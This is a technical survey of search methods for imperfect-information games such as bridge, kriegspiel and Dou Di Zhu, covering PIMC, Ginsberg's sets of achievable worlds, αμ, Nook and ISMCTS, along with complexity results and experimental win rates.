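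Li and colleagues (2025) give a different proof, which also helps show why random choices make the problem easier. It uses Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target $k$. Min secretly picks one of two scoring rules. Chance then draws one of the $n$ numbers, and Max sees it and keeps or rejects it. Under one rule, Max scores $nj$ for keeping the number $j$ and 0 for rejecting it. Under the other, Max scores $2k - nj$ for keeping it and $2k$ for rejecting.

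If the numbers that Max's plan keeps add up to $S$, Max averages $S$ under the first rule and $2k - S$ under the second. The plan therefore guarantees

$$\min(S,\, 2k - S),$$

which equals $k$ if $S = k$ and is smaller otherwise. Min counts as fully informed because nothing has happened yet when Min chooses.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8. If the target is 11, keeping 3 and 8 guarantees 11. If the target is 10, no combination adds up to it, and the best pure strategy, which must keep each number always or never, guarantees only 9. With a mixed strategy, Max can keep each number with any probability. Keeping each with probability 5/8 gives an average total of $16 \times 5/8 = 10$, which guarantees 10.

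This flexibility allows a program to find the best mixed strategy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Li and colleagues credit the algorithm to Koller and Megiddo (1992), who described all of Max's mixed strategies with a set of linear equations whose size grows in proportion to the tree. For any of these strategies, a program can find Min's best reply in linear time and use it to check whether the strategy guarantees a given average. The whole calculation takes polynomial time in the size of the tree. The method still can't solve a full bridge deal, because the tree is far too large to write down.

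### How the difficulty depends on what each side knows

Li and colleagues' 2025 paper classifies the problem of finding the best pure strategy by the information available to each side. A player may see everything, or may see only part of the game but remember it all. A side may also be a team whose members each remember what they have seen but don't share it. For games that include chance, such as a random deal, the results are:

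| | Min sees everything | Min sees part | Min is a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Max sees everything** | polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| **Max sees part** | NP-complete | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| **Max is a team** | NP-complete | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here, the program checks a plan by calculating Min's best reply. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is thought to be harder. When Min is a team, finding its best reply is itself hard, so even checking a plan may take too long.

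In bridge, declarer controls two hands and counts as a single player who sees part of the game. The defenders count as a team rather than one player because neither sees the other's cards. The best defence model treats them as one player who sees everything, which moves declarer's problem from the last column to the first. This makes the general problem easier, but it is still NP-complete.

The problem is much easier if chance plays no part. A single player who remembers everything can then find the best pure strategy in linear time, even without seeing Min's moves. If Min chose the deal, declarer would only need to check whether some plan works against every deal. When the deal is random, the problem is hard because declarer has to decide which worlds to give up.

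### Is an all-seeing opponent too pessimistic?

A search that assumes best defence may reject a move that would work against an opponent with less information. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian (2006), in *Overconfidence or Paranoia?*, tested how much such pessimism weakens play in kriegspiel, a form of chess where neither player can see the other's pieces and a referee announces events such as captures and illegal moves.

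They compared two ways of modelling the opponent. The paranoid search assumes that the opponent always finds the most damaging move and that the true position is the worst one consistent with what the player has seen. The overconfident search averages over the possible positions and assumes that the opponent moves at random. Each played 500 games at each search depth against an opponent that really did move at random, and another 500 against HS, an earlier program that treats kriegspiel as a set of games with everything visible. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses with 30 seconds per move, and the remaining games were draws:

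| Depth | Overconfident vs random | Paranoid vs random | Overconfident vs HS | Paranoid vs HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 won, 1 lost | 5 won, 2 lost | 19 won, 5 lost | 2 won, 7 lost |
| 2 | 50 won, 1 lost | 29 won, 3 lost | 16 won, 7 lost | 5 won, 5 lost |
| 3 | 32 won, 5 lost | 22 won, 4 lost | 10 won, 18 lost | 4 won, 14 lost |

When the two searches played each other, the overconfident one won more games in eight of the nine combinations of depths. In the ninth, it won 16% and lost 17%, a difference well within the 4-point margin of error.

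The overconfident search did worse against HS the deeper it looked. Parker and colleagues suggest that this is because a deeper search applies the wrong model of the opponent more times. A deeper search also leaves less time for sampling. In games against the random player, the average sample fell from 1,683 positions at depth 1 to 67 at depth 3.

Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, give an example of how overconfidence can lose a game. A player can accept a draw or let the opponent decide who wins. The overconfident player assumes that the opponent will decide at random, so it values both options equally. It picks between them with a coin toss and so gives the opponent a win half the time.

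The same paper tests games in which the researchers could vary how many moves were hidden. With nothing hidden, the two searches were evenly matched. Parker and colleagues prove that this must happen if the players search to the end and every game is a win or a loss. If Max can force a win, every reply by Min leaves Max winning, so the average over random replies is also a certain win. If Max can't, at least one reply leads to a position that Max can't be sure of winning, so the average is lower. The overconfident search therefore rates a position as a certain win only when Max can force one. When some moves were hidden, however, the overconfident search beat the paranoid search, and its advantage grew as more moves were hidden.

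These results count against assuming the worst about everything, but the best defence model is less extreme. Parker and colleagues describe Frank and Basin's assumptions as similar to their own paranoid model, and both let the opponent act on information that a real opponent wouldn't have. But the paranoid search also takes the minimum over the possible worlds, while the best defence model averages over them.

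If a move wins in thousands of positions and loses in one, the paranoid search will reject it in favour of a move that always draws. In kriegspiel, nearly every situation includes some possible position where the player loses, so the search rates all moves as equally bad and picks one at random. In the three-world tree, it would value both opening moves at 0, because every plan loses in at least one world, although one of the moves is worth 1/3 under best defence.

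Kriegspiel is also an unusually hard test for a model that assumes an all-seeing opponent. Parker and colleagues expect paranoid play to do better in games where the players have more information. A kriegspiel player may have to consider more than $10^{13}$ possible positions, while declarer in bridge starts with about 5 million possible deals and rules out more with every trick. The objection is therefore weaker in bridge, though it still applies to plays that rely on a defender's uncertainty, such as leading towards an unsupported king.

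A program can also combine several predictions about the opponent. Li and colleagues show that if Max assigns a probability to each predicted strategy for Min, the search can treat the mixture as a single known strategy. The work then also grows in proportion to the number of predicted strategies. If Max can only rank the predictions by plausibility, the search can find the best plan against the most plausible one and use the others to break ties.

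## How do sets of outcome vectors give an exact answer?

Vector minimaxing keeps one outcome vector at each of Max's turns. It goes wrong when it discards the vector that fits Max's plans elsewhere in the tree. An exact search keeps every vector that might still be useful and averages only when it returns to the current decision.

Ginsberg and Jaffray (2002), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning Under Partial Orders*, use a card drawn from a full pack to explain why the averaging must be delayed. One move wins if the card is an ace, and another wins if it is a spade. The second has the better chance, 1/4 against 1/13. But suppose Max must also win a second game with the same card, where the first move still wins with an ace but the second wins with a heart. No card is both a spade and a heart, so the second move can't win both games, while the first wins both with probability 1/13. A program that had already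 replaced "wins with a spade" with 1/4 would have lost the information needed to calculate this.

### One set for each thing Max can play for

Ginsberg had proved that labelling each position with a single set of winnable worlds only reproduces the clairvoyant answer. His solution is based on how bridge experts explain their play. An expert might say, "I could play for each defender to hold three hearts, or I could play for West to hold the queen of spades." Ginsberg therefore values a position by a list of the sets of worlds that Max could play for.

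Suppose two moves lead to positions with the lists $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$. The search combines them as follows:

$$\text{Max to move:}\quad \mathcal{F} \cup \mathcal{G}$$

$$\text{Min to move:}\quad \{\,F \cap G \;:\; F \in \mathcal{F},\; G \in \mathcal{G}\,\}$$

At Max's turn, Max can make either move, so Max has all the options on both lists. At Min's turn, Max needs a plan for each of Min's two moves. Because Min knows which world is the actual one, Max wins only in the worlds where both plans win.

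In the missing-queen hand, the list has one entry for the worlds where West has the queen and another for the worlds where East has it, but no entry for their union. For the same reason, the search can distinguish lines C and D in Ginsberg's queen-of-spades example.

The method also solves the five-world game, where vector minimaxing and payoff reduction both fail. After *a*, Max can play for worlds {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. After *b*, Max can play for {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. The four intersections are {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} and the empty set, so the best pure strategy guarantees 2/5.

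By Ginsberg's theorem, a set of worlds $T$ fits inside one of the sets on the list if and only if Max has a strategy that wins in every world in $T$ against a Min who sees everything. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. When Max is to move, any strategy starts with one move, so the worlds where it wins must fit inside a set on that move's list. When Min is to move, a strategy needs a continuation for each possible move, and it wins in a world only if all those continuations win there. The program picks the most probable set on the list, which gives the best pure strategy under the best defence model.

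Max can drop any set that fits inside another, but with 20 worlds the list could still contain 184,756 sets, the number of ways to choose 10 worlds from 20.

### Why pruning still works

Alpha-beta pruning compares values, but only some pairs of lists can be ranked. List $\mathcal{F}$ is no better than list $\mathcal{G}$ if every set in $\mathcal{F}$ is contained in some set in $\mathcal{G}$. If Max already has a move with list $\mathcal{G}$, and Min's first reply to another move leads to $\mathcal{F}$, the search can abandon the second move because Min's remaining replies can only shrink the sets further.

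It is harder to justify a cut when several turns separate the two positions. Write $\vee$ for Max's rule and $\wedge$ for Min's. Suppose Max will choose between $u$ and $v$, but Min moves first and could go to $m$ instead. The value of Min's position is

$$m \wedge (u \vee v) = (m \wedge u) \vee (m \wedge v).$$

The two sides are equal because pairing $m$'s sets with everything on a combined list gives the same result as pairing them with each list separately. If $v$ is no better than something Max could already get at an earlier turn, then $m \wedge v$ is no better either, so it adds nothing to Max's options and the search can ignore $v$.

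Values that obey this rule, and a few simpler ones, form what mathematicians call a distributive lattice. Ginsberg and Jaffray proved that such distant cuts are always safe if the values form a distributive lattice, and that they can otherwise give wrong answers. Their counterexample uses a card whose suit only Min knows. The possible values are a loss, a certain win, and a win if the card belongs to one particular suit. A special rule gives Max a certain win whenever Max can choose between two different suits. The table works backwards from the last move:

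| Player to move | Options | Full search | With the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min | clubs or a loss | loss | clubs |
| Max | hearts or the result above | hearts | certain win |
| Min | diamonds or the result above | loss | diamonds |
| Max | clubs or the result above | clubs | certain win |

Max can already play for clubs on the first move, so once the search finds clubs at the last move, it skips the remaining option there. This cut would be harmless in an ordinary game, but here it changes the answer for the whole game because clubs and hearts together make a certain win. Ginsberg's lists have no such rule, and he proved that they form a distributive lattice.

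### How large an ending can it solve?

Ginsberg's program stored the sets as binary decision diagrams, which compactly represent logical conditions such as "West holds the queen of spades but not the 7 of hearts". It solved endings with 16 cards quickly and endings with 32 cards in about a minute. With 32 cards left, declarer sees 16, and the other 16 can be divided between the defenders in 12,870 ways. Ginsberg and Jaffray report that Frank, Basin and Matsubara's approximate search had taken an average of 571 seconds on problems with 13 cards.

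But each extra card made Ginsberg's program about 100 times slower. At that rate, adding one more trick, or four cards, would turn a minute into about 190 years. Ginsberg and Jaffray give a shorter time for 32 cards, "a matter of a few seconds", but adding a single card would more than cancel a speedup of that size.

### Achievable sets

To play full deals, Ginsberg gave up computing the whole list. Declarer has to pick one set in the end, so the program only needs to find a good one. He calls a set of worlds achievable if Max has a plan that wins in all of them. The program builds one from a sample of deals:

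1. It starts with an empty set $A$.
2. It takes the next deal in the sample and checks whether $A$ would still be achievable with that deal added.
3. If so, it adds the deal. If not, it leaves the deal out.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tried every deal.

The check in step 2 is much easier than the full problem, which is hard because Max must decide which deals to give up. In the check, Max either has a plan that wins in every deal in the set or doesn't, so an ordinary minimax search with values of 0 and 1 is enough.

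The result depends on the order of the deals. Suppose a sample has one deal where West holds the queen of spades and five where East has three hearts, and no plan works for both kinds. If the program starts with the deal where West holds the queen, it finds a plan that works for only one deal in six. Ginsberg addresses this with squeaky wheel optimization, a technique from industrial scheduling. The program moves the deals it left out towards the front and tries again. Here that produces a plan for five deals in six, but the method may still miss the best set in other cases.

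A plan can also fit the sample too closely. If $A$ contains deals where West has two or three hearts and the next deal gives West four, the program first tries to cover all deals where West has two, three or four. If that broader set isn't achievable, it adds only the new deal.

This is the corrected search that did much better than PIMC on the Bridge Master problems but gained only about 0.1 International Match Points per deal in ordinary play. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 1998 world championship contest, where PIMC solved 5, and 14 of 18 from a harder 1990 contest, where PIMC solved 8. The program took about a minute per deal, fast enough for normal play.

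### αμ: the same idea with a limit on depth

Cazenave and Ventos designed αμ to give a usable answer at any stage of a deal, even when there isn't time to search to the end. It works with outcome vectors, so 110 means the same as Ginsberg's set {1, 2}, and each position has a Pareto front instead of a list of sets. A number $M$ limits how many of Max's own moves the search looks ahead. Dummy's cards count as Max's moves, so $M = 3$ covers about a trick and a half. The search proceeds as follows:

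1. It samples a number of worlds, usually 20.
2. It tries sequences of moves until Max has made $M$ of them. Min's moves don't count towards the limit.
3. It then solves each remaining world double dummy and records 1 if declarer makes the contract and 0 otherwise. This gives one vector.
4. Where Max is to move, it puts the vectors from all the moves into one front and removes any that another vector matches or beats in every world.
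5. Where Min is to move, it takes one vector from each reply's front and keeps the lowest entry in each world. It does this for every possible combination, then removes the vectors it doesn't need.
6. At the current decision, it chooses the move whose front contains the vector with the highest average.

Min can play some cards only in some worlds. In the other worlds, the search treats those cards as wins for Max, so they don't affect the result there.

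Cazenave and Ventos work through an example of step 5 with three worlds. One reply by Min leads to the front {011, 110}. The other leads to a position where Max has three moves, worth 110, 101 and 100. The search drops 100 because 101 is at least as good in every world, which leaves {110, 101}. The four combinations are:

| | 110 | 101 |
|---|---|---|
| **011** | 010 | 001 |
| **110** | 110 | 100 |

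The vector 110 dominates both 010 and 100, so the front for Min's position is {001, 110}. Max can guarantee 2/3 by playing for worlds 1 and 2 after either reply. All four vectors combined in the table average 2/3, so vector minimaxing would have to break a tie after each reply. Only one of the four combinations gives 2/3, and the others give 1/3.

In the three-world tree from the section on non-locality, *D* has the front {100, 011} and *E* has {100}. Combining them gives 100 and 000, so the front for Min's position is {100}. The search correctly values Max's opening move at 1/3.

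### Why looking further ahead can only lower the estimate

With $M = 1$, αμ is PIMC. Each card has one vector, and the vector's average is the share of sampled deals in which playing that card leads to making the contract.

Raising $M$ replaces some of these double dummy results. Suppose the search stops at a position where Max is to move, and the solver returns 111 because each world has a winning card. Searching one move further gives a separate vector for each card, such as 110 and 011. Neither vector can add a win, because the solver had already chosen the best card in each world. Combining fronts at earlier turns can't restore a lost world, so the estimate at the start can only fall or stay the same. If the search reaches the end of the game and includes all possible worlds, the answer is exact under the best defence model.

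Cazenave and Ventos use this property to save time. Their program searches with $M = 1$, then $M = 2$, and so on, and stores its results in a table. It can stop early in two situations:

- **Early cut.** Suppose Max's first move has the front {110, 011}, and the stored result for the second move is 110. Further search can only make the second move worse, so the program skips it.
- **Root cut.** Suppose the best move had an estimate of 70% at the previous depth. If a move still has 70% at the new depth, the program can stop, because no other move can do better.

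With 20 worlds and full deals, the average time per move was:

| | Without table or cuts | With table and both cuts |
|---|---|---|
| $M = 1$ (PIMC) | 0.096 s | – |
| $M = 2$ | 1.306 s | 0.363 s |
| $M = 3$ | 18.678 s | 1.228 s |

The cuts make the search with $M = 3$ about 15 times faster, but it still takes 13 times as long as PIMC.

### The first 500 deals

The first tests used a contract of nine tricks without trumps. αμ played as declarer against two PIMC defenders. Cazenave and Ventos kept only deals where PIMC estimated declarer's chances at between 30% and 70%, since most other deals are won or lost whatever the program does. Each version played the same 500 deals:

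| Cards in the deal | Worlds | $M = 1$ (PIMC) | $M = 2$ | $M = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 20 | 60.2% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| 52 | 40 | 62.4% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 36 | 20 | 46.4% | 47.8% | 48.2% |

These gains are small for a sample of this size. In the first row, $M = 2$ won 14 more deals than PIMC, and $M = 3$ won 9 more. A percentage based on 500 deals has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The comparison is more precise because the programs played the same deals, but how much more depends on how often their results differ. In a later test, the results of PIMC and αμ with $M = 3$ differed on 10.6% of deals. At that rate, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 deals, so a lead of 9 could easily be luck. A lead of 14 is more convincing, but it disappeared when both programs used 40 worlds.

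Doubling the number of worlds improved PIMC by 2.2 points, more than it gained from looking three moves ahead with 20 worlds. Adding worlds also takes far less computation, since it only doubles the number of deals to solve.

αμ and PIMC rarely chose different cards. With 20 worlds, they differed at 169 of 13,000 decisions when $M$ was 2 and at 276 when $M$ was 3.

### Larger tests

For the published version of the paper, Cazenave and Ventos changed the design. They kept playing until 200 deals had ended differently for PIMC and for αμ with $M = 3$, then counted how many of those αμ had won. Multiplying αμ's lead on these deals by how often they occur gives the gain over all deals:

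| Cards in the deal | Deals with different results | Share of these won by αμ | Gain over all deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.4% | 62.0% | 0.6 points |
| 36 | 3.8% | 54.5% | 0.3 points |
| 40 | 5.8% | 55.0% | 0.6 points |
| 52 | 10.6% | 58.0% | 1.7 points |

The shares have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the results for 36 and 40 cards are compatible with no advantage. The other two results are better evidence of an advantage.

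The clearest results came from a contract to take all 13 tricks without trumps, where a single wrong guess defeats the contract. Over 10,000 deals with 20 worlds, αμ with $M = 4$ and PIMC had different results on 374 deals, and αμ made the contract on 67.9% of those. This is about seven standard errors from an even split, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But αμ made about 134 more contracts than PIMC overall, which is only 1.3 per 100 deals.

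### Making αμ faster

Cazenave, Legras and Ventos (2021), in *Optimizing αμ*, added several ways to save work without changing the result of a search:

- If a world is already lost in every vector at one of Min's positions, the program stops solving that world anywhere below it.
- If no winnable worlds remain, the program stops searching the position. If only one remains, a single double dummy search settles the result.
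- If one of Max's moves wins in every world at the current depth, the program doesn't check the others.
- If Min's replies so far have made a position no better than what Max could get at any earlier turn, the program skips Min's remaining replies.

Together, these reduced the time per move from 3.020 to 1.032 seconds for full deals with 20 worlds and $M = 3$. They depend heavily on each other. Without the third one, a move took 3.566 seconds, longer than with none of them. Running the double dummy searches on six processor threads roughly halved the time again when there were many worlds.

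This speed allowed a fairer comparison with PIMC. Cazenave and colleagues varied the number of worlds from 20 to 320 and found that PIMC's results levelled off below αμ's. With $M = 2$, αμ also beat PIMC when both took about the same time per move, so its advantage doesn't come just from more computation.

Searching beyond $M = 2$ didn't improve the results further. This could be partly because the sample was small. A defender holds any given missing card in only about half of the sampled deals, so each card a defender plays in the search rules out many worlds. After two tricks, a sample of 20 worlds may be down to one or two, and Max is again playing as if the cards were visible. But sample size can't be the full explanation, since deeper search didn't help with 320 worlds either.

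The researchers also compared αμ with WBridge5, a program by Yves Costel that won the world computer championship from 2016 to 2018. Each pair of declarers played the same 10,000 deals in the 13-trick contract against three kinds of defence, one of which could see all the cards:

| αμ compared with | Defenders | Deals with different results | Share of these won by αμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBridge5 | PIMC | 812 | 56.7% |
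| WBridge5 | WBridge5 | 755 | 42.8% |
| WBridge5 | see all cards | 567 | 69.7% |
| PIMC | PIMC | 757 | 55.1% |
| PIMC | WBridge5 | 687 | 56.9% |
| PIMC | see all cards | 467 | 64.7% |

αμ has its biggest lead against defenders who see everything, which is the kind of opponent it assumes. It did worse than WBridge5 when WBridge5 was also defending. Cazenave and colleagues suggest, after talking to Costel, that WBridge5 may benefit there because as declarer it partly models the defenders on itself.

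Storing results for reuse is harder with fronts than with numbers. When an ordinary alpha-beta search stops early, its result is still a valid upper or lower limit on the true value. *Generalisation of Alpha-Beta Search for AND-OR Graphs With Partially Ordered Values* (Li, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2022) shows that when values can't always be ranked, the result may be neither. The paper's algorithm stores both an upper and a lower limit for each position. It can also start from the double dummy result as an upper limit, much as αμ does.

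In tests on randomly generated problems and a simplified two-player card game, the algorithm usually visited fewer positions than the alternatives and was much faster when players had many moves to choose from. But handling large sets takes time. In some tests with Ginsberg's lists, a search that stored nothing was faster, and in some card games with large decks, pruning took more time than it saved.

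### Other card games

The original αμ records only wins and losses, but many card games count points. *Trick Costs for αµ and New Relatives* (Bounan and Edelkamp, 2024) replaces the 1s and 0s with scores and extends the algorithm to teams. Bounan and Edelkamp tested it on bridge and on belote, a French game for two partnerships where the cards in each trick are worth points. Each pair of programs played 100 deals twice, swapping sides in between.

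αμ beat PIMC by 0.2% of the points in belote and 1.8% in bridge. Neither figure means much. When the researchers matched a program against itself, where the true difference is zero, the measured difference was as large as 3.5% in belote and 2.1% in bridge.

Bounan and Edelkamp also give a small example in which αμ's assumption about the opponent can cause a mistake. Clubs are trumps, and two players have two cards each. South holds the ace of clubs and the 2 of spades, while North holds the aces of spades and hearts and doesn't know whether South's small card is a spade or a heart. If South leads the 2 of spades, North wins with the ace, and South takes the last trick with the trump. If South leads the ace of clubs, it wins, and North must throw away one of the two aces. Half the time North throws the ace of spades, and South's 2 wins as well. Leading the ace of clubs is worth 1.5 tricks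 on average, compared with 1 for leading the 2. αμ assumes that North knows which ace to keep, so it values both leads at 1 and may choose the wrong one.

Their alternative, Fusion, has each simulated player choose according to what that player could know. It gets this example right but scored slightly below αμ in both games, though the differences could be noise.

*Knowledge-Based Paranoia Search in Trick-Taking* (2021) describes a simpler related method for skat, which searches for a forced win, a plan that succeeds however the hidden cards lie. In Ginsberg's terms, it tests whether the set of all remaining worlds is achievable. The program makes this more likely by first ruling out worlds, for example when a player fails to follow suit. The method avoids the hardest part of the problem, deciding which worlds to give up, but it can't choose between plans that each work in only some worlds.

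### Does Nook use αμ?

Ventos also helped build Nook, a bridge program from the French company NukkAI. In March 2022, Nook and eight human world champions each played declarer on 800 deals against the same computer defenders. Nook scored higher than the humans in 67 of 80 sets of ten deals, according to *Bridge to Explainable AI*. Noam Brown, an AI researcher at Meta, pointed out in Fortune (2022) that Nook did no bidding and never played with humans at the table.

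NukkAI did not reveal how Nook works, and there is no public evidence that αμ contributed to this result. *Bridge to Explainable AI* offers a guess, based on press reports and the company's research papers, that Nook uses neural networks for the first few tricks and then a combination of probabilistic logic and Monte Carlo sampling. Brogan, in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, says that Nook is based on probabilistic inductive logic programming, a method of learning rules that include probabilities.

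## Does a single tree over information sets cure the problem?

αμ removes strategy fusion by keeping a separate result for each sampled world, but the sets of results can become too large to handle. Information set Monte Carlo tree search (ISMCTS) keeps just one average for each move and still makes the player choose without knowing the world. The method comes from Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Whitehouse (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty*, extended it and tested it on more games.

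### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good a move is by playing many games to the end instead of solving the position. In each iteration, the program starts from the current position, follows moves already in its tree, adds one new move, and finishes the game with random moves. It then adds the result to the running total of every position it passed through.

Inside the tree, the program has to balance repeating moves that have done well against trying moves it knows little about. A common rule is to choose the move $c$ with the highest value of

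$$\frac{r(c)}{n(c)} + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(c)}},$$

where $r(c)$ is the total reward from the iterations that played $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of those iterations, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and $k$ is a constant. The second term grows slowly while the program neglects a move, so the program eventually tries the move again. At an opponent's turn, $r(c)$ counts the opponent's reward. After the last iteration, the program plays the move it has visited most.

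PIMC can use this method instead of a double dummy solver by building a separate tree for each sampled world. Except where noted, Whitehouse compares ISMCTS with this form of PIMC.

### One tree for every world

ISMCTS builds a single tree, where each position stands for everything the searching player has seen so far. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The program samples a new world that fits what the searching player knows.
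2. It moves down the tree, considering only moves that are legal in that world. If it reaches a position where some legal move isn't in the tree yet, it adds one.
3. It finishes the game in that world with random moves.
4. It adds the result to the totals along the path. At each position on the path, it also adds 1 to the availability count $n'(c)$ of every move that was legal, whether or not it chose that move.

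The next iteration uses a different world but the same totals. An opponent's legal moves depend on the cards the opponent holds in the sampled world, so the selection formula needs a correction:

$$\frac{r(c)}{n(c)} + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln n'(c)}{n(c)}}.$$

Without this correction, the program would treat a rare move as neglected when the move was usually illegal. Suppose the program has visited a position 10,000 times, and one move was legal on 10 of those visits and chosen on 5. With $k = 0.7$, the value that Cowling and colleagues used, the correction lowers the second term from 0.95 to 0.48. They point out that if every world contains some rare move, an uncorrected search spends nearly all its time exploring.

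### A guess between two worlds

Whitehouse changes the two-world tree so that going right pays a certain 0.5. Going left still leads to a choice between *a*, which scores +1 in world 1 and −1 in world 2, and *b*, which does the opposite. The table follows the first six visits to that choice in one possible run:

| Visit | World | Move | Result | Average for *a* | Average for *b* | Average for left |
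|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | *a* | +1 | +1 | – | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | *b* | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | *a* | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | *b* | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | *a* | +1 | +1/3 | 0 | +1/5 |
| 6 | 2 | *a* | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two lucky visits, left looks like a certain win, as it does to PIMC. But the program keeps only one set of totals for *a* and *b* and draws a new world on each visit, so whichever move has the better total wins in only half of the worlds that follow. The average for left therefore settles at 0, its true value, and the program chooses right.

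ISMCTS samples a new world on every iteration because, as Whitehouse notes, using the same world for many iterations in a row would bias the shared totals towards moves that are good in that world.

### Moves that the other player can't see

In bridge, everyone sees each card as it is played. In other games, a player may put a card face down or move a piece without revealing which piece it is. Cowling and colleagues describe three versions of ISMCTS, which make different assumptions about such moves. If the opponent puts a card face down, they work as follows:

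| Version | What the searching player sees | How the opponent chooses the card |
|---|---|---|
| Single-observer | which card it is | by the results of each card |
| Single-observer with partially observable moves | only that the opponent played a card | at random |
| Multiple-observer | only that the opponent played a card | by the results of each card |

The first version brings strategy fusion back, since the player can prepare a different reply to each hidden card. The second merges the hidden cards into one branch, which removes the error but also discards the statistics needed to tell which card the opponent should prefer.

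The multiple-observer version solves this by keeping one tree per player. On the opponent's turn, the program chooses a card using the opponent's tree, where each card has its own branch. It then moves down both trees at once, following a single branch for "a card face down" in the searching player's tree. This takes more memory and time. If every move is visible, all three versions are equivalent.

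### Does ISMCTS beat PIMC?

Whitehouse's main test was Dou Di Zhu, a Chinese card game where one player, the landlord, plays against two others and the first to run out of cards wins. A reduced version, mini Dou Di Zhu, has two players and 18 cards. In each test, ISMCTS and PIMC took the same seat against the same PIMC opponents. The table gives their win rates, with those of a version of PIMC that could see all the cards:

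| Game | Iterations per decision | ISMCTS | PIMC | PIMC seeing all cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Dou Di Zhu | 4,000 | 67.2% | 62.7% | – |
| Dou Di Zhu, 1,000 deals | 10,000 | 42.0% | 42.4% | 54.0% |
| Dou Di Zhu, 5,000 deals | 10,000 | 42.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% |

ISMCTS was better in the small game but not in the full one. Whitehouse calls the last two results approximately equal. But each program played all 5,000 deals 75 times, so PIMC's lead of 1.3 points is unlikely to be luck.

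The number of possible moves helps explain the result. Players in Dou Di Zhu can lead many combinations of cards. The landlord's opponents had about 88 possible leads in any one deal, but about 1,500 across a sample of 1,000 deals. A shared tree needs a branch for each possible lead, so with 10,000 iterations ISMCTS rarely searched past the opponents' first lead. Each PIMC tree contains only the moves that are legal in one deal.

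Whitehouse argues that ISMCTS still helps where hidden cards matter most. In the 166 deals where seeing the cards raised PIMC's win rate by more than 25 points, ISMCTS won 38.4% of games and ordinary PIMC won 31.6%. However, Whitehouse used the same games to select these deals and to measure PIMC's win rate, so deals where PIMC was unlucky were more likely to be selected, and PIMC looks worse than it is. The same bias makes PIMC look better in the 133 deals where it did better than the version that saw the cards. In those deals, ordinary PIMC won 53.0% of games and ISMCTS won 45.2%. Replaying the selected deals would have shown how much of the advantage was real.

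ISMCTS did better in Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation, a board game where players see the positions of the opponent's pieces but not their identities. With 10,000 iterations per decision, all three versions of ISMCTS did much better than PIMC on the Dark side. On the Light side, the multiple-observer version led PIMC by about 4.4 points. The three versions had similar results, although the game has hidden moves.

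ISMCTS also takes two to four times as long per iteration. Given equal time in this game, multiple-observer ISMCTS was slightly worse than PIMC at one second per move and significantly better at three seconds or more. It won 30 of 64 games against experienced human players. In Spades, a trick-taking game, ISMCTS won 58.3% of games against a commercial program from AI Factory, and the company then used a version of ISMCTS in its app.

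The least favourable results came from a hidden version of noughts and crosses. Players try to get four in a row on a four-by-four board without seeing each other's marks, and discover a mark only by trying to play on its square. With 10,000 iterations, multiple-observer ISMCTS did best among the programs that couldn't see the marks, PIMC came second, and the two single-observer versions came last. The basic single-observer version treats the hidden marks as visible, so it still has strategy fusion.

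With more than 1.5 seconds per move, both the basic single-observer version and the multiple-observer version performed worse relative to PIMC. Whitehouse attributes this to both versions assuming that the opponent knows more than it does. A deeper search often finds that such an opponent can't lose, so all moves look equally bad and the program plays at random.

### What the simulated opponent knows

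This pessimism comes from the first step of each iteration, when the program samples a world that fits the searching player's knowledge. That player's real cards are the same in every sample, so the simulated opponent can learn the best replies to those cards without seeing them.

In a simple example, Max places a coin under a cup and Min calls heads or tails. Before Max places the coin, multiple-observer ISMCTS can value the game correctly at about half a point, because Min's tree has one branch for both placements. Once the coin is down, it is the same way up in every sampled world, so Min's statistics soon favour the right call and the value falls to 0. This is strategy fusion on the opponent's side, and keeping a tree for each player doesn't remove it.

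ISMCTS can also make the opponent too weak by sharing statistics between worlds that the opponent *can* tell apart. Whitehouse calls this "strategy fission". In the five-world game from the section on non-locality, Min knows the world and plays *a* or *b*. Single-observer ISMCTS keeps one set of totals for Min across all five worlds, so Min can't choose a different move in each. Max's best reply to either move then wins in three of the five worlds, so the search values the game at 3/5. PIMC values it at 1, and the real value is 1/2.

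### Does it solve non-locality?

Whitehouse claims in the thesis abstract that ISMCTS can solve both strategy fusion and non-locality, the dependence of a good choice on other parts of the game tree. But Whitehouse also acknowledges that the basic algorithm does not solve non-locality. In the five-world game, ISMCTS still samples all five worlds equally after Min's move, so it chooses *l* and *R*, as PIMC does, and guarantees only 1/5.

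The claim rests on an extended version of multiple-observer ISMCTS, which makes three changes:

- Each opponent has a separate tree for each thing they might know, such as each secret role in a game with hidden roles. This removes strategy fission.
- The program draws inferences from the opponents' moves, using its own simulations to predict what they would do in each world.
- Some iterations sample worlds where the searching player's own cards or role are different, because the opponents consider those worlds possible. Whitehouse calls this self-determinization.

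For the inference, the program records how often each world led to each move during its search. Suppose the opponent makes a move that appeared in $n$ iterations, of which $c(w)$ used world $w$. The program updates the probability of each world to

$$(1-\lambda)\,P(w) + \lambda\,\frac{c(w)}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of all iterations that included the move. Whitehouse weights the update this way so that rarely visited moves don't change the probabilities too much.

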